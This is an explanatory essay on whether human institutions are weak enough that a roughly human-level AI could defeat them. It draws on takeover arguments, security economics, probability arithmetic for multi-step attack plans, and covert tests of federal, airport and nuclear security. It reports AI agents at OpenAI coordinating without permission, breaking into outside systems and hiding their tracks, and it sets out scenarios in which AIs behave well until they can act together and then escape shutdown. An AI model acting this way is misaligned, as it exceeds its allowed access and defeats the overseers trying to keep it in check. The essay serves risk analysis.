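# How far human institutions fall short of optimal defense against a coordinated adversary

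## The argument that adequate plans would be enough

In the debate over the risks of advanced artificial intelligence, the low-bar argument is that human institutions are so far from optimal defense that a merely adequate plan could defeat them. On this view, companies, utilities and governments are so slow, divided and poorly secured that an AI system of roughly human ability might overpower them with a plan that a competent person could have written. The argument does not depend on superintelligence, an AI system far more capable than any human. The more familiar worry is that such a system would win with plans and weapons that nobody could anticipate.

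Optimal defense is the best protection defenders could achieve with their existing resources and knowledge if they coordinated fully. It would still be imperfect, since even a country that shared every warning and fixed every known flaw would suffer some losses. An adequate plan is far from the best possible but good enough to succeed against the defenders as they are. A coordinated adversary is an attacker, or many attackers acting as one, that pursues a single goal and adapts to what defenders do. Today's criminals and spies, taken together, are not a coordinated adversary, because they want different things and often compete. A decisive advantage is enough power that the rest of humanity cannot reverse the outcome.

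The argument has four premises:

1. Institutions defend themselves far below their potential.
2. An attacker needs to beat only the defense that exists, however much better it could have been.
3. A capable AI system, or many acting together, could make and carry out an adequate plan.
4. The human response would come too late.

None of the four premises is about whether an AI system would ever want to attack. Few writers who support one of them defend all four.

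### Three levels of success

"Defeat" can mean very different things. Suppose a water utility serves a town of 80,000 people. If an intruder gets into the office computers and reads the maintenance records, that is a breach, which is entry to a system, and the water supply is unaffected. If the intruder then stops the pumps for four days, that is disruption, the interruption of what a society needs. The town trucks in bottled water, the hospital postpones operations, and engineers restart the pumps by hand. Lasting control would mean that the intruder decides who gets water next month and next year, and that the town cannot change this by replacing the computers, sending in the police or calling on the national government. A decisive advantage is lasting control over the whole world.

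The second premise therefore means different things at different levels, and a plan that is adequate for a breach can be hopeless for lasting control. Against a breach, "the defense that exists" is the utility's own small computer staff. Against lasting control, it includes everyone who might come to the town's aid, up to the army.

### The case from incompetence

*The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios*, posted on the forum LessWrong in March 2026, is the most direct defense of the first two premises. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence.) It criticizes well-known stories of AI takeover such as *AI 2027*, in which the AI wins through stealth, large numbers of copies and, late in the story, biological or nanotechnological weapons. The AI needs these advantages because the story gives it a reasonably functional opponent. The post argues that a lesser system could be enough,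 because "ordinary chess is sufficient against an opponent who keeps forgetting the rules." This system would be slightly above human level in the fields that matter and able to do new scientific work, but unable to improve itself rapidly. A competent civilization would catch and contain it, but the post argues that ours probably would not.

It asks researchers to take undignified failures seriously, such as a ministry ordering a laboratory to switch off its safety filters because they hurt industry, or companies leaving out a safety technique that would add 2 percent to costs. Other examples are people openly helping a visibly hostile AI because they find it exciting or profitable, and officials playing down the first deaths.

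Its evidence comes from the AI industry. A programming error at OpenAI reversed the sign of a training signal, so the model learned to produce the sexually explicit text that human raters had marked down. The staff were asleep and noticed only when the run had finished. Meta's director of alignment, whose job is to keep AI systems working toward their intended goals, had to run to her computer to stop an AI agent from deleting her email. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, says he wrote a memo calling the company's security "egregiously insufficient" and later lost his job.

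These cases support the first premise in the industry where it may matter most, but they are weaker evidence than they look. They were chosen as illustrations, and the post does not include a count of how often somebody caught such a mistake in time. The two technical mishaps were also accidents, with no adversary behind them. A more serious case came a few months later, when OpenAI's own AI agents coordinated without permission and broke into outside companies' systems. Unlike in the two mishaps, the defenders faced something that adapted and hid its tracks. Leech and Fraser (2026), in *Two Reports on the OpenAI-Hugging Face Attack*, write that the company repeatedly failed, over two months, to monitor, detect and respond to what was happening on its own infrastructure.

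The reasoning also has a gap between the first premise and the third. Distance from optimal defense measures how much defenders could improve, not how strong they are. A grandmaster on a bad day plays far below potential and still beats nearly everyone. Supporting the low-bar argument therefore requires comparing the actual defense with a particular attacker, not just listing the defenders' blunders.

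One reader of the post reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, the lead author of *AI 2027*, does not regard the US government in that scenario as competent. A commenter agreed in reply that many existing scenarios assume incompetence, "just not enough of it". Another reader thought institutional competence was one of the largest sources of disagreement about AI risk: optimists point to methods that could keep AI safe, while pessimists may agree that the methods could work but doubt that the organizations involved will use them properly.

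The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised a more general version of this worry earlier, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He considered whether there is some level of technology at which civilization almost certainly suffers devastation by default, for instance because cheap biological tools let anyone with basic training kill millions. His hypothesis doesn't require a coordinated adversary, but it concerns devastation, which could happen without anyone winning.

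### The case from numbers

The best-known defense of the third premise is *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, an essay by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell. Karnofsky (2022) supposed that AI systems would have about the same abilities as skilled people working remotely, rather than the superintelligence usually discussed. The danger would then come from how many of them there were.

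The estimate is based on current AI systems, which take far more computation to create than to run. Karnofsky assumed that training the first human-level system would take about 10<sup>30</sup> arithmetic operations and that running one copy would take about 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. Dividing the first figure by the second gives 10<sup>16</sup> seconds of running time, or roughly 300 million years. The computing power used to create the system could therefore run some 300 million copies for a year. That is more than 1,000 times the workforce of Intel or Google, more than 100 times the US armed forces including reserves, and between 5 and 10 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and they could research how to run more copies on the same machines.

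Karnofsky compared the situation to a vast and growing population of skilled humans on another planet trying to bring down civilization using only the internet. He conceded that people could shut down the servers the AIs ran on, many of which would be in a few places. He answered that the AIs would mostly behave well until they could act together, and would meanwhile acquire human allies and property beyond the reach of a shutdown. Karnofsky called this part "necessarily speculative", but the argument depends heavily on it, because it explains how a large population would gain lasting control. In his view, keeping AI scarce would not remove the danger, since any system that got free could multiply on whatever computing power it could rent or steal.

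Unlike the argument about incompetence, Karnofsky's does not depend on the defenders being foolish, though he remarks that security holes are widespread. A well-run civilization might also lose to several hundred million coordinated opponents. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, imagines 50 million minds, each more capable than any Nobel Prize winner and able to take ten actions for every human one. He judges that such a "country" would have "a fairly good shot at taking over the world" if it chose to. His scenario relies on genius as well as numbers, so it is not evidence that an adequate plan would be enough. Amodei also believes that people can overcome the risks if they act decisively.

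Large numbers of AI agents already exist. Axios' *The bot population bomb* (2026) describes rapid growth during 2025 in bots' share of web traffic. But numbers matter to the argument only if the AIs act together, and the sharpest objections in the comments on *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* question whether they would. One reader asked why AI systems belonging to different companies would trust each other. Whatever lets one AI verify another's intentions would probably help human overseers too, and an overseer could pose as a fellow conspirator. Karnofsky replied that nobody should take effective oversight for granted, and that the essay covered only what would happen if AIs did aim at defeating humanity. That is a fair limit on the essay, but it leaves coordination as an assumption. The OpenAI agents of 2026 show that copies run by one company can organize themselves, but not whether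 rival companies' systems would do so with each other.

A second reader observed that slave revolts have usually failed. Karnofsky, answering a related question, said that collisions between human populations have often been disastrous for the losing side, and that AIs might gather enough resources to overpower everyone at once. A third reader argued that if AIs won and destroyed the human economy, they would lose their own electricity, so they would need perhaps a million robots to run power plants, move fuel and build more robots. Someone replied that the AIs could live off existing chips and scrap for decades. Even so, they would still need a working power supply, and breaking into computers would not give them one.

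### Would the response come too late?

Karnofsky expected some warning signs before an AI takeover but doubted that people could act on them in time. Civil wars also have warning signs, yet the parties move quickly from peace to fighting once they see a chance of success. One commenter disagreed, arguing that waiting quietly would be too risky for a hostile AI because humans would keep building rivals to it. On this view, the AI would have to seize computing power early, and people would probably notice.

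*Will there be warning shots?* (2025), part of the online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, states the fourth premise most strongly: "Superintelligences don't give warning shots." The low-bar argument cannot use this claim because it no longer assumes superintelligence. A weaker attacker makes more mistakes and needs more time. As a reader of the low-competence post noted, trouble from such systems would probably lack a sharp turning point, which leaves room for many disasters big enough to stop chip factories or research laboratories but small enough to leave survivors. AI development might then stall before any system could kill everyone. Supporters of the low bar therefore have to argue from how slowly institutions act.

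Yudkowsky and Soares describe the general reaction to AI systems that deceived their developers or tried to escape in laboratory tests as a collective shrug. *The Lemoine Effect*, another part of the supplement, predicts that people may go on calling such behavior harmless until it becomes harmful. Their main precedent is COVID-19, which had not led to a worldwide ban on the riskiest virus research by August 2025, even though scientists could not rule out a laboratory leak as its source.

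However, the comments on *The Case for Low-Competence ASI Failure Scenarios* include the hope that a near-miss with severe damage might make organizations much more careful, and therefore more competent. A commenter replying in the same thread guessed that most futures in which humanity survives include such an event. The summer of 2026 provided a mild test. After the attack by its agents, OpenAI slowed its development of frontier models, according to Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026), and more than 100 companies signed an open letter warning of AI-powered cyberattacks. The slowdown was a serious response because it required a sacrifice, whereas signing a letter takes little effort. Neither step shows that the companies would notice the next intrusion sooner.

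Defenders may also have no attack to respond to. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* (2025), from the research institute Soares leads, predicts that superintelligent systems will end up in control of important infrastructure without any hostile act. If people hand them the power grid or the financial system because it is convenient, the early steps toward lasting control would look like ordinary business.

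### Easy to hurt, hard to defeat

Opponents of the low-bar argument can accept nearly everything in the first premise. In their view, societies are hard to defeat even though they are easy to hurt. The divisions that make institutions slow also mean that an attacker has no single place to capture. There are thousands of utilities, many governments and separate armies, and the loss of one alerts the others. People improvise when systems fail. An attacker that wants lasting control has to keep winning against opponents who now know it exists, and an AI of human ability might well decide not to take that risk, a possibility that *How dangerous is human-level AI?* takes seriously. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may be much harder than destruction, since the winner may have to be safe from future attacks as well as present ones. A RAND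 study of AI and human extinction and the programmer Vitalik Buterin's exchange with Kokotajlo raise similar doubts.

Karnofsky partly agrees. He calls civilization "pretty robust" because it came through two world wars and a century of upheaval without seeming close to collapse. But he worries in particular about a threat with human skills that can outnumber humanity, because nothing in that record resembles it. The disagreement is largely about how far the past is a guide, and the available evidence covers different levels of attacker success.

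| Kind of evidence | Level it can speak to | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Theory of imperfect defense, including the odds of plans with many steps | All three | Relates quantities without supplying their values |
| Covert tests of guards and protected sites | Breach | Testers do not go on to seize power |
| Simulated attacks on computer networks | Breach | No society surrounds the network and responds |
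| Real intrusions into critical networks | Breach, sometimes disruption | Intruders may not want to do all the damage they could |
| The response to COVID-19 | Disruption | A virus has no plan |
| Blackouts and large software outages | Disruption | Nobody exploits the failure |
| Comparisons of accidents with attacks | Disruption | Attackers choose their moment, so the match is loose |
| Recovery from war and disaster | The step from disruption to lasting control | Survivors kept human allies and suppliers |
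| The record of human attackers | Lasting control | Humans cannot copy themselves |
| Scenario studies of AI against humanity | Lasting control | Judgment stands in for observation |

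## What theory says about imperfect defense

Economists have an explanation other than incompetence for why institutions might defend themselves far below their potential. Security costs money, and each extra dollar buys less of it, so at some point a sensible organization stops spending. A former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) told Computer Weekly that companies "by and large, try to behave rationally" about such spending. If so, breakable systems are to be expected even where nobody has made a mistake.

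### How much a rational defender spends

The standard model comes from two business-school professors. Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, asked how much a firm should pay to protect a set of information, such as a customer list. They take three quantities as given: the loss from a breach, the probability that somebody attacks, and the vulnerability *v*, which is the probability that an attack succeeds if the firm spends nothing extra. The first two multiplied together give *L*, so the expected loss without extra spending is *vL*. Spending *z* dollars lowers the chance that an attack succeeds from *v* to *S*(*z*, *v*), the breach function. More spending always helps, each further dollar helps less than the one before, and no finite sum brings the risk to zero. The firm chooses *z* to maximize

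[*v* − *S*(*z*, *v*)] *L* − *z*,

which is the expected loss avoided minus the money spent. The best choice is the point where one more dollar of security prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss. Beyond that point the firm gets safer and poorer.

How soon it reaches that point depends on the shape of *S*. Gordon and Loeb solved the problem for two classes of function, in which α and β measure how productive the spending is:

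- Class I: *S* = *v* / (α*z* + 1)<sup>β</sup>, with α > 0 and β ≥ 1
- Class II: *S* = *v*<sup>α*z* + 1</sup>, with α > 0

In both classes the best investment never exceeds 1/*e* (about 37 percent) of the expected loss. Lelarge (2012), in *Coordination in Network Security Games*, proved the same ceiling for every breach function that is log-convex in spending, meaning that each further dollar cuts the remaining risk by at most the same percentage as the dollar before it.

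To prove this, suppose the firm has spent the best amount, *x*, and an expected loss of *R* remains. The last dollar spent reduced the expected loss by one dollar, or a fraction 1/*R*. Each earlier dollar cut the loss remaining at that point by at least that fraction, so the original expected loss was at least *R* × *e*<sup>*x*/*R*</sup>. Spending as a share of the original loss is therefore at most (*x*/*R*) × *e*<sup>−*x*/*R*</sup>, which is never larger than 1/*e*.

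A firm with a 50 percent chance of losing $10 million has an expected loss of $5 million, so the ceiling on its spending is about $1.84 million. The best amount is often lower. In Class I with β = 1, the ceiling is 25 percent of the expected loss, or $1.25 million. If α is such that the firm's best amount reaches this ceiling, spending the $1.25 million halves its risk from 50 to 25 percent. Halving the risk again would cost another $2.5 million and prevent only $1.25 million in expected losses, so a well-informed, well-run firm would stop there and accept the remaining 25 percent chance of losing $10 million.

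Under Class II, some systems are too vulnerable to be worth protecting. In one of Gordon and Loeb's examples, with *L* at $400,000, the firm should spend nothing on information whose vulnerability is below about 10 percent or above about 70 percent. An organization's weakest systems may therefore be ones it has sensibly chosen not to protect.

The 37 percent ceiling does not hold in general. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson constructed breach functions that meet all the original assumptions but for which the best spending approaches 50 percent of the expected loss. If one smoothness condition is relaxed, it approaches 100 percent. In these examples a finite sum removes the threat almost completely, so spending that much is worthwhile. Willemson also saw no reason to assume that either of the original classes of breach function describes a real organization.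 In addition, the attacker in the model never reacts to the defense. An attacker who does react can make higher spending worthwhile, according to Bono (2026) in *The Adversarial Discount*.

More important for the low-bar argument, Gordon and Loeb assumed a firm that cares only about average losses. They excluded national assets, as well as catastrophic losses, which decision-makers would pay extra to avoid. Their model can explain why a retailer's customer database is easy to steal, but it doesn't imply that a government protects its nuclear weapons as lightly.

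### Who pays for insecurity

The firm in the example counted only its own losses. Suppose a breach also costs its customers and neighbors $40 million. With the same breach function, spending about $4.3 million minimizes the total cost to everyone and leaves an 11 percent chance of a breach. The firm still spends only $1.25 million, which leaves a 25 percent chance. Full coordination would remove the extra 14 percentage points of risk, but the remaining 11 percent would persist even under optimal defense. The Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) likewise concludes that private firms may rationally invest less than would be best for society because attacks impose costs on outsiders.

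*Why Information Security is Hard* (Anderson, 2001) is the classic account of these incentives. When an American customer disputed a cash machine withdrawal, for example, the bank had to prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the customer had to prove the bank wrong, which was almost impossible. Banks there grew careless and eventually suffered epidemics of fraud, although they spent more on security than American banks. The American banks spent their money better because they bore the losses.

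The same reasoning applies to harm done to strangers. Anderson cites the economist Hal Varian's remark that people might happily pay $100 for antivirus software to protect their own computers, but would hardly pay $1 to stop those computers from being used to attack Amazon or Microsoft. Software companies have their own reasons to neglect security. When the most popular product tends to take the whole market, companies profit by shipping early and repairing later. Strict security also makes work harder for the outside developers whose programs attract customers to a platform. NCSC's *Cyber chief*, a statement of November 2026, makes much the same complaint twenty-five years later, blaming "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organizations with longstanding weaknesses that AI can now uncover.

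This supports the first premise well, because it predicts weak defenses across whole industries without relying on anecdotes. But it also means that changing who pays could close part of the gap without any new technology. The European banks did lose their complacency, though only after the fraud had spread.

### Walls with many owners

Incentives get more complicated when many owners share one defense. Varian (2004), in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, building on a 1983 paper by the economist Jack Hirshleifer, distinguished three cases with the picture of a walled city:

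- **Weakest link:** the wall varies in height, and the city is as safe as its lowest stretch. An office network is like this if one careless branch lets an intruder into all the others.
- **Total effort:** the wall's strength depends on the sum of everyone's work, as when many people test the same piece of software.
- **Best shot:** the city has several walls and only the highest matters. A vaccine is an example, because one laboratory's success can protect everybody.

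In Varian's model, when protection depends on total effort or on the single best effort, the owner with the most to gain relative to cost makes all the effort and the others free ride. The group gets less protection than would be best for it, but the most motivated owner still sets the level. In a weakest-link system, the least motivated owner sets the level, because nobody gains from making more effort than that owner, so even careful owners rationally cut back to match.

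Divided ownership does the most damage in the weakest-link case. When owners differ in how much security costs them, a weakest-link system becomes less reliable as owners join, because each new owner might be the one with the highest costs. Twenty utilities on such a network would be about as safe as the one with the smallest budget or the least to lose. A total-effort system becomes more reliable as owners join, because a new owner might be the one who can do the work cheaply.

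Varian finds that a weakest-link system divided among identical owners can reach the level of defense that is best for society, however many owners there are. Defense falls short when the owners differ. It can also fall short because of what they expect of each other. Hirshleifer found a range of stable outcomes, down to one in which nobody does anything because nobody expects the others to. Making owners pay for all the harm they cause does not reliably fix this, but a legal minimum standard of care can, because each owner then knows what to expect from the rest.

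Sharing information can also make up for some of the division. Bono models a defender with many systems and asks how much a warning from one system helps detect attacks on another. If warnings carry over completely, the attacker gains nothing from having more places to attack. If they do not carry over at all, and the defender's effort is spread more thinly as the number of systems grows, the protection of each system shrinks toward zero. But no organization has enough reason to pay for warnings that mostly help others. Bono suggests, without a formal proof, that firms overspend on private defenses that only push attackers toward other firms and underspend on shared detection. Shared warnings also cannot stop the initial spread of an attack through a common supplier, and can only help catch what the attacker does afterwards.

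Which of the three cases applies depends on what the attacker wants. An attacker who only wants a breach can get in at the weakest point. If the attacker wants lasting control over the world, humanity's defense is closer to best shot, because one strong survivor might be enough to undo that control, unless the survivors all depended on the same few suppliers or machines.

### One breach and a ten-step plan

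To see how large this difference can be, suppose that 20 organizations each independently stop 90 percent of attacks and that an attacker tries each of them once. If the aim is to keep the attacker out of all 20, the chance of success is 0.9<sup>20</sup>, or 12 percent, so the defense fails 88 percent of the time. If the aim is for at least one organization to hold, the defense fails only when all 20 fall, and the chance of that is 0.1<sup>20</sup>, or one in a hundred billion billion.

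Better defenses help less when attacks are cheap enough to repeat. If each organization stops 99 percent of attacks, the chance of at least one breach drops to 18 percent, but ten attacks on each organization raise it back to 87 percent. This matters because AI agents can probe thousands of targets at almost no additional cost, as *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) points out.

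An attacker who wants more than a breach needs a plan with many steps, and there the multiplication works for the defenders. A plan with ten independent steps, each 80 percent likely to succeed, works only 11 percent of the time (0.8<sup>10</sup>). That figure is very sensitive to the assumptions:

| Ten-step plan | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| One attempt, 80% per step | 11% |
| Ten independent attempts, none detected | 68% |
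| Up to ten attempts, but each failure has a 50% chance of exposing the attacker and ending the campaign | 19% |
| One attempt, with a second try allowed at each step | 66% |
| One attempt, where a single shared flaw opens all ten steps | 80% |
| Ten independent attempts, none detected, 60% per step | 6% |

The 68 percent figure assumes that failed attempts go undetected, and detection lowers it to 19 percent. A failed attempt to enter a company's network may well go unnoticed, but it is hard to imagine a failed attempt to take over a power grid going unnoticed. Retries therefore probably help an attacker much more with breaching systems than with gaining lasting control. The 68 percent figure also assumes that retries are independent. An attacker who fails because of a misunderstanding will fail again for the same reason, and a thousand copies of one AI system may all share that misunderstanding.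 In that case, the large numbers in Karnofsky's argument would add labor without adding a thousand separate chances of success.

Defenses can also fail together, and this gives the attacker the best chance of success. If ten locks take the same key, a plan that requires opening all ten depends on getting just one key. Similarly, if the 20 organizations all rely on one product, and so either all fall or none do, the chance that at least one falls drops from 88 to 10 percent, but the chance that all of them fall rises from practically zero to 10 percent. A shared point of failure is more dangerous against an attacker who can pick targets than against accidents that strike at random.

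All of these percentages are assumptions. Someone who thinks the bar is low can choose 90 percent per step and retries that go unnoticed, a skeptic can choose 60 percent and quick exposure, and both will have correct arithmetic. It would be more useful to measure how often failed attacks go unnoticed and how much supposedly separate institutions have in common.

### Does AI help attackers first?

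Varian also briefly analyzed a defender facing an adversary. If defense costs the defender less, relative to what is at stake, than attack costs the attacker, the attacker gives up and the defender does just enough to keep the attacker from returning. If the ratio is reversed, the defender has to make the greatest possible effort, and the attacker keeps attacking. Most human attackers need to make a profit, and the security researchers Dinei Florêncio and Cormac Herley use this to explain why so many weak systems escape attack. Cheap AI labor could move many of those systems from the first situation to the second.

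Anderson gave a separate reason to think that attack is easier. In his example, a large program has a million flaws, each of which takes a billion hours of testing to find on average. An attacker who tests for 1,000 hours a year finds about one flaw. A government defender who tests for 10 million hours a year finds about 10,000, but the chance that these include the attacker's flaw is only 1 percent. (The paper gives 100,000 and 10 percent, apparently an arithmetic slip; the corrected figures strengthen the point.) A weak attacker can therefore break into a program that a far richer defender has been inspecting all year. Anderson saw some ways around this problem, such as a single change that removes a whole class of flaws.

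AI could provide another. Suppose that it makes testing a thousand times cheaper for both sides. The attacker now finds about 1,000 flaws a year. But the defender has 10 billion hours of testing and misses only about 45 of the million flaws, so the chance that the attacker holds even one flaw unknown to the defender is around 4 percent. The attacker had an advantage because neither side could test much of the program, and that advantage disappears once the richer side can test nearly all of it. The hard part is then repairing the flaws on machines that people are using.

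*One does not simply defend agentically*, a September 2026 NCSC post by Dave Chismon, the agency's chief technology officer for architecture, takes up this difficulty. It starts from the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that attackers have technical problems and defenders have political ones. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports Chismon's argument that an attacker's AI gets a clear signal of whether the break-in worked. Automated systems do well with such signals, but defensive work often has no clear sign of success. A failed attack means only that the attacker did not get in, while a bad repair or a badly chosen firewall rule can shut down the business it was meant to protect. Chismon wrote that board members may see little difference between an outage caused by an attacker and one caused by a defender, except that "the board can't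 shout at an attacker over the phone." A person therefore has to weigh each defensive action and answer for it, which happens at human speed.

Bono similarly argues from theory that defenders can reduce their disadvantage by running automated attacks on themselves, but must then fix each flaw they find while keeping everything running and compatible. There are signs of this imbalance in practice. According to *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), language models write plausible but false reports of software flaws in seconds, and experts then spend hours or days checking them. The paper forecasts that defensive AI may restore the balance in the long run, although attackers can also manipulate the defensive systems.

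The reply to Chismon is that defenders control their own systems. They can inspect them without breaking in, and can often repair a flaw before any attacker knows of it. They also decide what each user and program may do. In *Agentic AI for Cyber Resilience*, Li and Zhu (2025) describe defensive agents that isolate a suspect machine, change access rights, and link an unusual login to probing from months before. They would have these agents handle routine cases alone and pass the high-stakes ones to people. In *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, the UK AI Security Institute also expects AI to help defenders harden systems and detect threats faster. Chismon accepts much of this but disagrees mainly about timing, and recommends starting with low-risk uses, such as summaries of threat reports for human analysts. The NCSC is building a system of defensive agents,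 Cyber Shield, to find and fix weaknesses in government networks and critical infrastructure.

So far the evidence on timing is mixed. Software makers issued patches at record rates in the summer of 2026, and by late September nobody had observed a comparable rise in attacks, according to Martin. That would fit defenders patching first, but it may only mean that attackers had not caught up yet. By November, the title of another NCSC post, *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, suggested that attackers were speeding up. A patch also protects only the organizations that install it, and those with the least money or motivation will probably install it last.

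Limiting privileges is the part of the reply that depends least on winning this race, because the defender doesn't need to know which flaw the attacker will use. If tighter access rights cut an attacker's chance at each step from 80 to 60 percent, the chance that at least one of ten undetected attempts at the ten-step plan succeeds falls from 68 to 6 percent. The owner still has to pay for the change and deal with complaints from staff who lose access.

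## Covert tests of guards and protected sites

Economic theory predicts that many sites will be weakly guarded, but not how weakly. One way to find out is a covert test, in which someone carries in a forbidden item to see whether the guards notice. The guards do not know they are being tested, so they should behave as usual. US government auditors have run such tests at federal buildings, hospitals and airports.

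### Federal buildings and hospitals

The Federal Protective Service (FPS) oversees about 13,000 contract guards, who screen visitors at roughly 2,500 government buildings. *Federal Protective Service* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, describes 27 covert tests at 14 of these buildings. Investigators carried a police baton, pepper spray or a multi-tool with a knife in a backpack of ordinary belongings. Guards found the item in 14 of the 27 tests. FPS also tests its own guards, and they missed the item in about half of the 488 tests with usable records from 2020 through 2023.

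GAO chose the 14 buildings deliberately and classed 11 of them as high-risk, so they do not represent all federal buildings. Even if the buildings had been chosen at random, a result of 14 out of 27 tests would be consistent with a true detection rate anywhere from about one-third to two-thirds. The agency's own tests make a rate near half more plausible, although GAO considered the records of those tests too unreliable to use for much beyond the outcomes.

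The items were also minor ones that many people legally carry on the street. Guards found more than 750,000 prohibited items over the same four years. If they missed as many as they found, about 750,000 more came in unnoticed, and most of those evidently did no harm. A guard who misses a pocketknife may also still be able to stop a gunman, and FPS guards stopped armed attacks in 2019, 2021 and 2022. But GAO has also tested guards with more dangerous items, and in 2009 its investigators carried bomb components into federal buildings undetected.

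A visitor who fails also faces few consequences. Guards who find an item that is legal elsewhere tell its owner to take it away. Someone with a 50 percent chance of getting past the guards on each try has an 88 percent chance of succeeding at least once in three independent tries.

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) had worse results. For GAO's *Facility Security* (2026), investigators carried a multi-tool with an illegally long blade into 30 VA medical facilities during 2025, and staff did not detect it at any of them. Most of these were not failures by guards, because 28 of the facilities had no metal detectors and were not required to install them. Of the other two, one had a detector that was not in use, and at the other the detector sounded an alarm but nobody questioned the investigator.

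GAO also tested how staff would react to an investigator who sat in a waiting room for five minutes, apparently drinking from a bottle labeled vodka. Staff stepped in during only one of 26 tests, even though security personnel were nearby in eight of the others. Tolerance might explain this, since VA police learn to treat a troubled veteran as a patient first. Missing equipment cannot, because the drinking was in plain view. Investigators also tried to enter nonpublic areas at 16 facilities, and at eight they got into places such as treatment rooms, storage areas and a laboratory for drawing blood. They made these attempts where they saw an opening, so the result is not a general failure rate for hospital doors.

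Some of this weakness is a choice. Managers at one medical center thought metal detectors would spoil the welcoming atmosphere, and others worried about slower entry and staffing costs. At least 94 percent of surveyed outpatients said they felt safe. A hospital could reasonably decide, as in Gordon and Loeb's model, that more security would cost more than it saved, but it would normally record that decision. VA's own risk assessments from late 2022 to March 2025 listed 3,609 vulnerabilities with recommended remedies, and for more than 80 percent of them the department did not document whether it would act.

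### Airport checkpoints

The most famous result comes from Transportation Security Administration (TSA) checkpoints. *How Not to Red Team* (Zenko) reports that in 2015, auditors working for the Inspector General of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) got weapons and fake explosives through in 67 of 70 attempts. The figure became public only because someone leaked it to ABC News. The tests covered body scanners, the software that interprets the scans, and the screeners who follow up on what it flags, according to later testimony from the DHS Office of Inspector General (2019).

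Accounts of the testers' skill conflict. Press reports suggested they were specialists by calling them a red team, meaning people authorized to attack an organization to test its defenses. A former head of TSA had argued that undercover testers know the agency's procedures better than any terrorist would. But the Inspector General, John Roth, told Congress that the auditors had no "specialized background or training". His account deserves more weight because they worked for him, and it makes the result more damaging. Still, they were not ordinary travelers, since Roth's office had completed 115 audits in eleven years and presumably knew a good deal about how checkpoints work. The result did not surprise TSA, because its own tests had shown similar failures, according to Defense Daily's *TSA’s Own Covert Testing Showed Failures, DHS IG Says*.

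In 2017 the auditors tested 20 airports. In its public summary, the DHS Office of Inspector General (2017) reported weaknesses in screeners' performance, equipment and procedures but withheld the results. Fortune (2017) cites an ABC News source who put the failure rate "in the ballpark" of 80 percent. Both well-known airport figures therefore come from leaks. Outsiders cannot check how hard the items were to find or, for 2017, how many tests the auditors ran.

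Test results since then have remained secret, but the official response to one of them is public. The auditors tested checkpoints again in 2025, shortly after DHS began letting passengers keep their shoes on. One finding led the Inspector General to send an urgent letter to the Homeland Security secretary, Kristi Noem, on August 26, according to *Duckworth Demands DHS Rescind Noem’s Reckless ‘Shoes On’ Airport Screening Policy*, from Senator Tammy Duckworth's office. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reports that investigators questioned whether screening technology could support the new policy. The department then restricted a key finding to 13 people, none of them TSA leaders, so the auditors could not properly discuss the problem with the TSA, which had to fix it.

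TSA missed a legal deadline in January 2026 for its formal response. Noem testified that the department had carried out every recommendation, but by March the Inspector General had received no evidence of this. Price (2026) reports in *Mullin defends TSA shoes-on policy after congressman calls classified briefing ‘very concerning’* that Noem's successor, Markwayne Mullin, told a House hearing in November that the shoes-on policy had never put travelers at risk. Outsiders cannot judge who is right about the risk. The missed deadline is still good evidence for the low-bar argument's claim that institutions respond slowly, because the warning was specific and came from inside the government.

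### Behind the checkpoint

A checkpoint is only one barrier. Security technologist Bruce Schneier, who coined "security theater" to describe TSA, told Rahmanan for *An ode to America's most useless federal agency* (2026) that the most important improvements since September 11, 2001 were reinforced cockpit doors and passengers who fight back. A hijacker who gets a knife past the screeners still has to overcome both. Screening matters partly because a bomber does not have to overcome either.

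Screening can also deter people whom it would not reliably catch. Rahmanan reports that hijackings of US airliners fell from 26 in 1972 to two in 1973, after the government introduced universal screening with much more primitive equipment. Screening may not account for the whole drop, but covert tests would miss any deterrent effect because testers do not risk prison. Deterrence would probably matter less to an AI system that used human couriers, since the couriers, not the system, would face arrest.

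Several imperfect barriers make a strong defense only if they fail independently. The Y-12 nuclear complex in Tennessee stores weapons-grade uranium behind fences, sensors, cameras and armed guards. One night in July 2012, three peace activists, including an 82-year-old nun, got through the fences and painted slogans on the outer wall of the uranium storage building. The sensors raised an alarm, but the Energy Department's inspector general found that guards had grown used to false alarms and that cameras were out of order, in one case for about six months. Guards inside the building heard the activists hammering on the wall and mistook the noise for maintenance work. One contractor maintained the equipment and another employed the guards, who had to compensate for broken equipment while repairs waited.

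The barriers failed together. Because false alarms were routine, a working sensor did little good, and without the cameras the guards could not quickly check what had set it off. The activists never got inside the building and had no means of taking uranium, so their intrusion does not show how the guards would have fared against armed thieves. It is also a single case that became famous because the defense failed.

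### Mock attacks on nuclear power plants

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tests something closer to the whole defense of a site. Every three years it stages mock attacks at each US commercial nuclear power plant. According to the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors*, inspectors in 2025 first studied a plant's guard positions and worked through possible attacks on a model of the site. Then, with help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command, they wrote scenarios aimed at the plant's likely weaknesses. A mock attack force tried to reach and "destroy" enough safety equipment to damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. Electronic gear simulated the weapons, and a separate shift of guards protected the plant against real threats.

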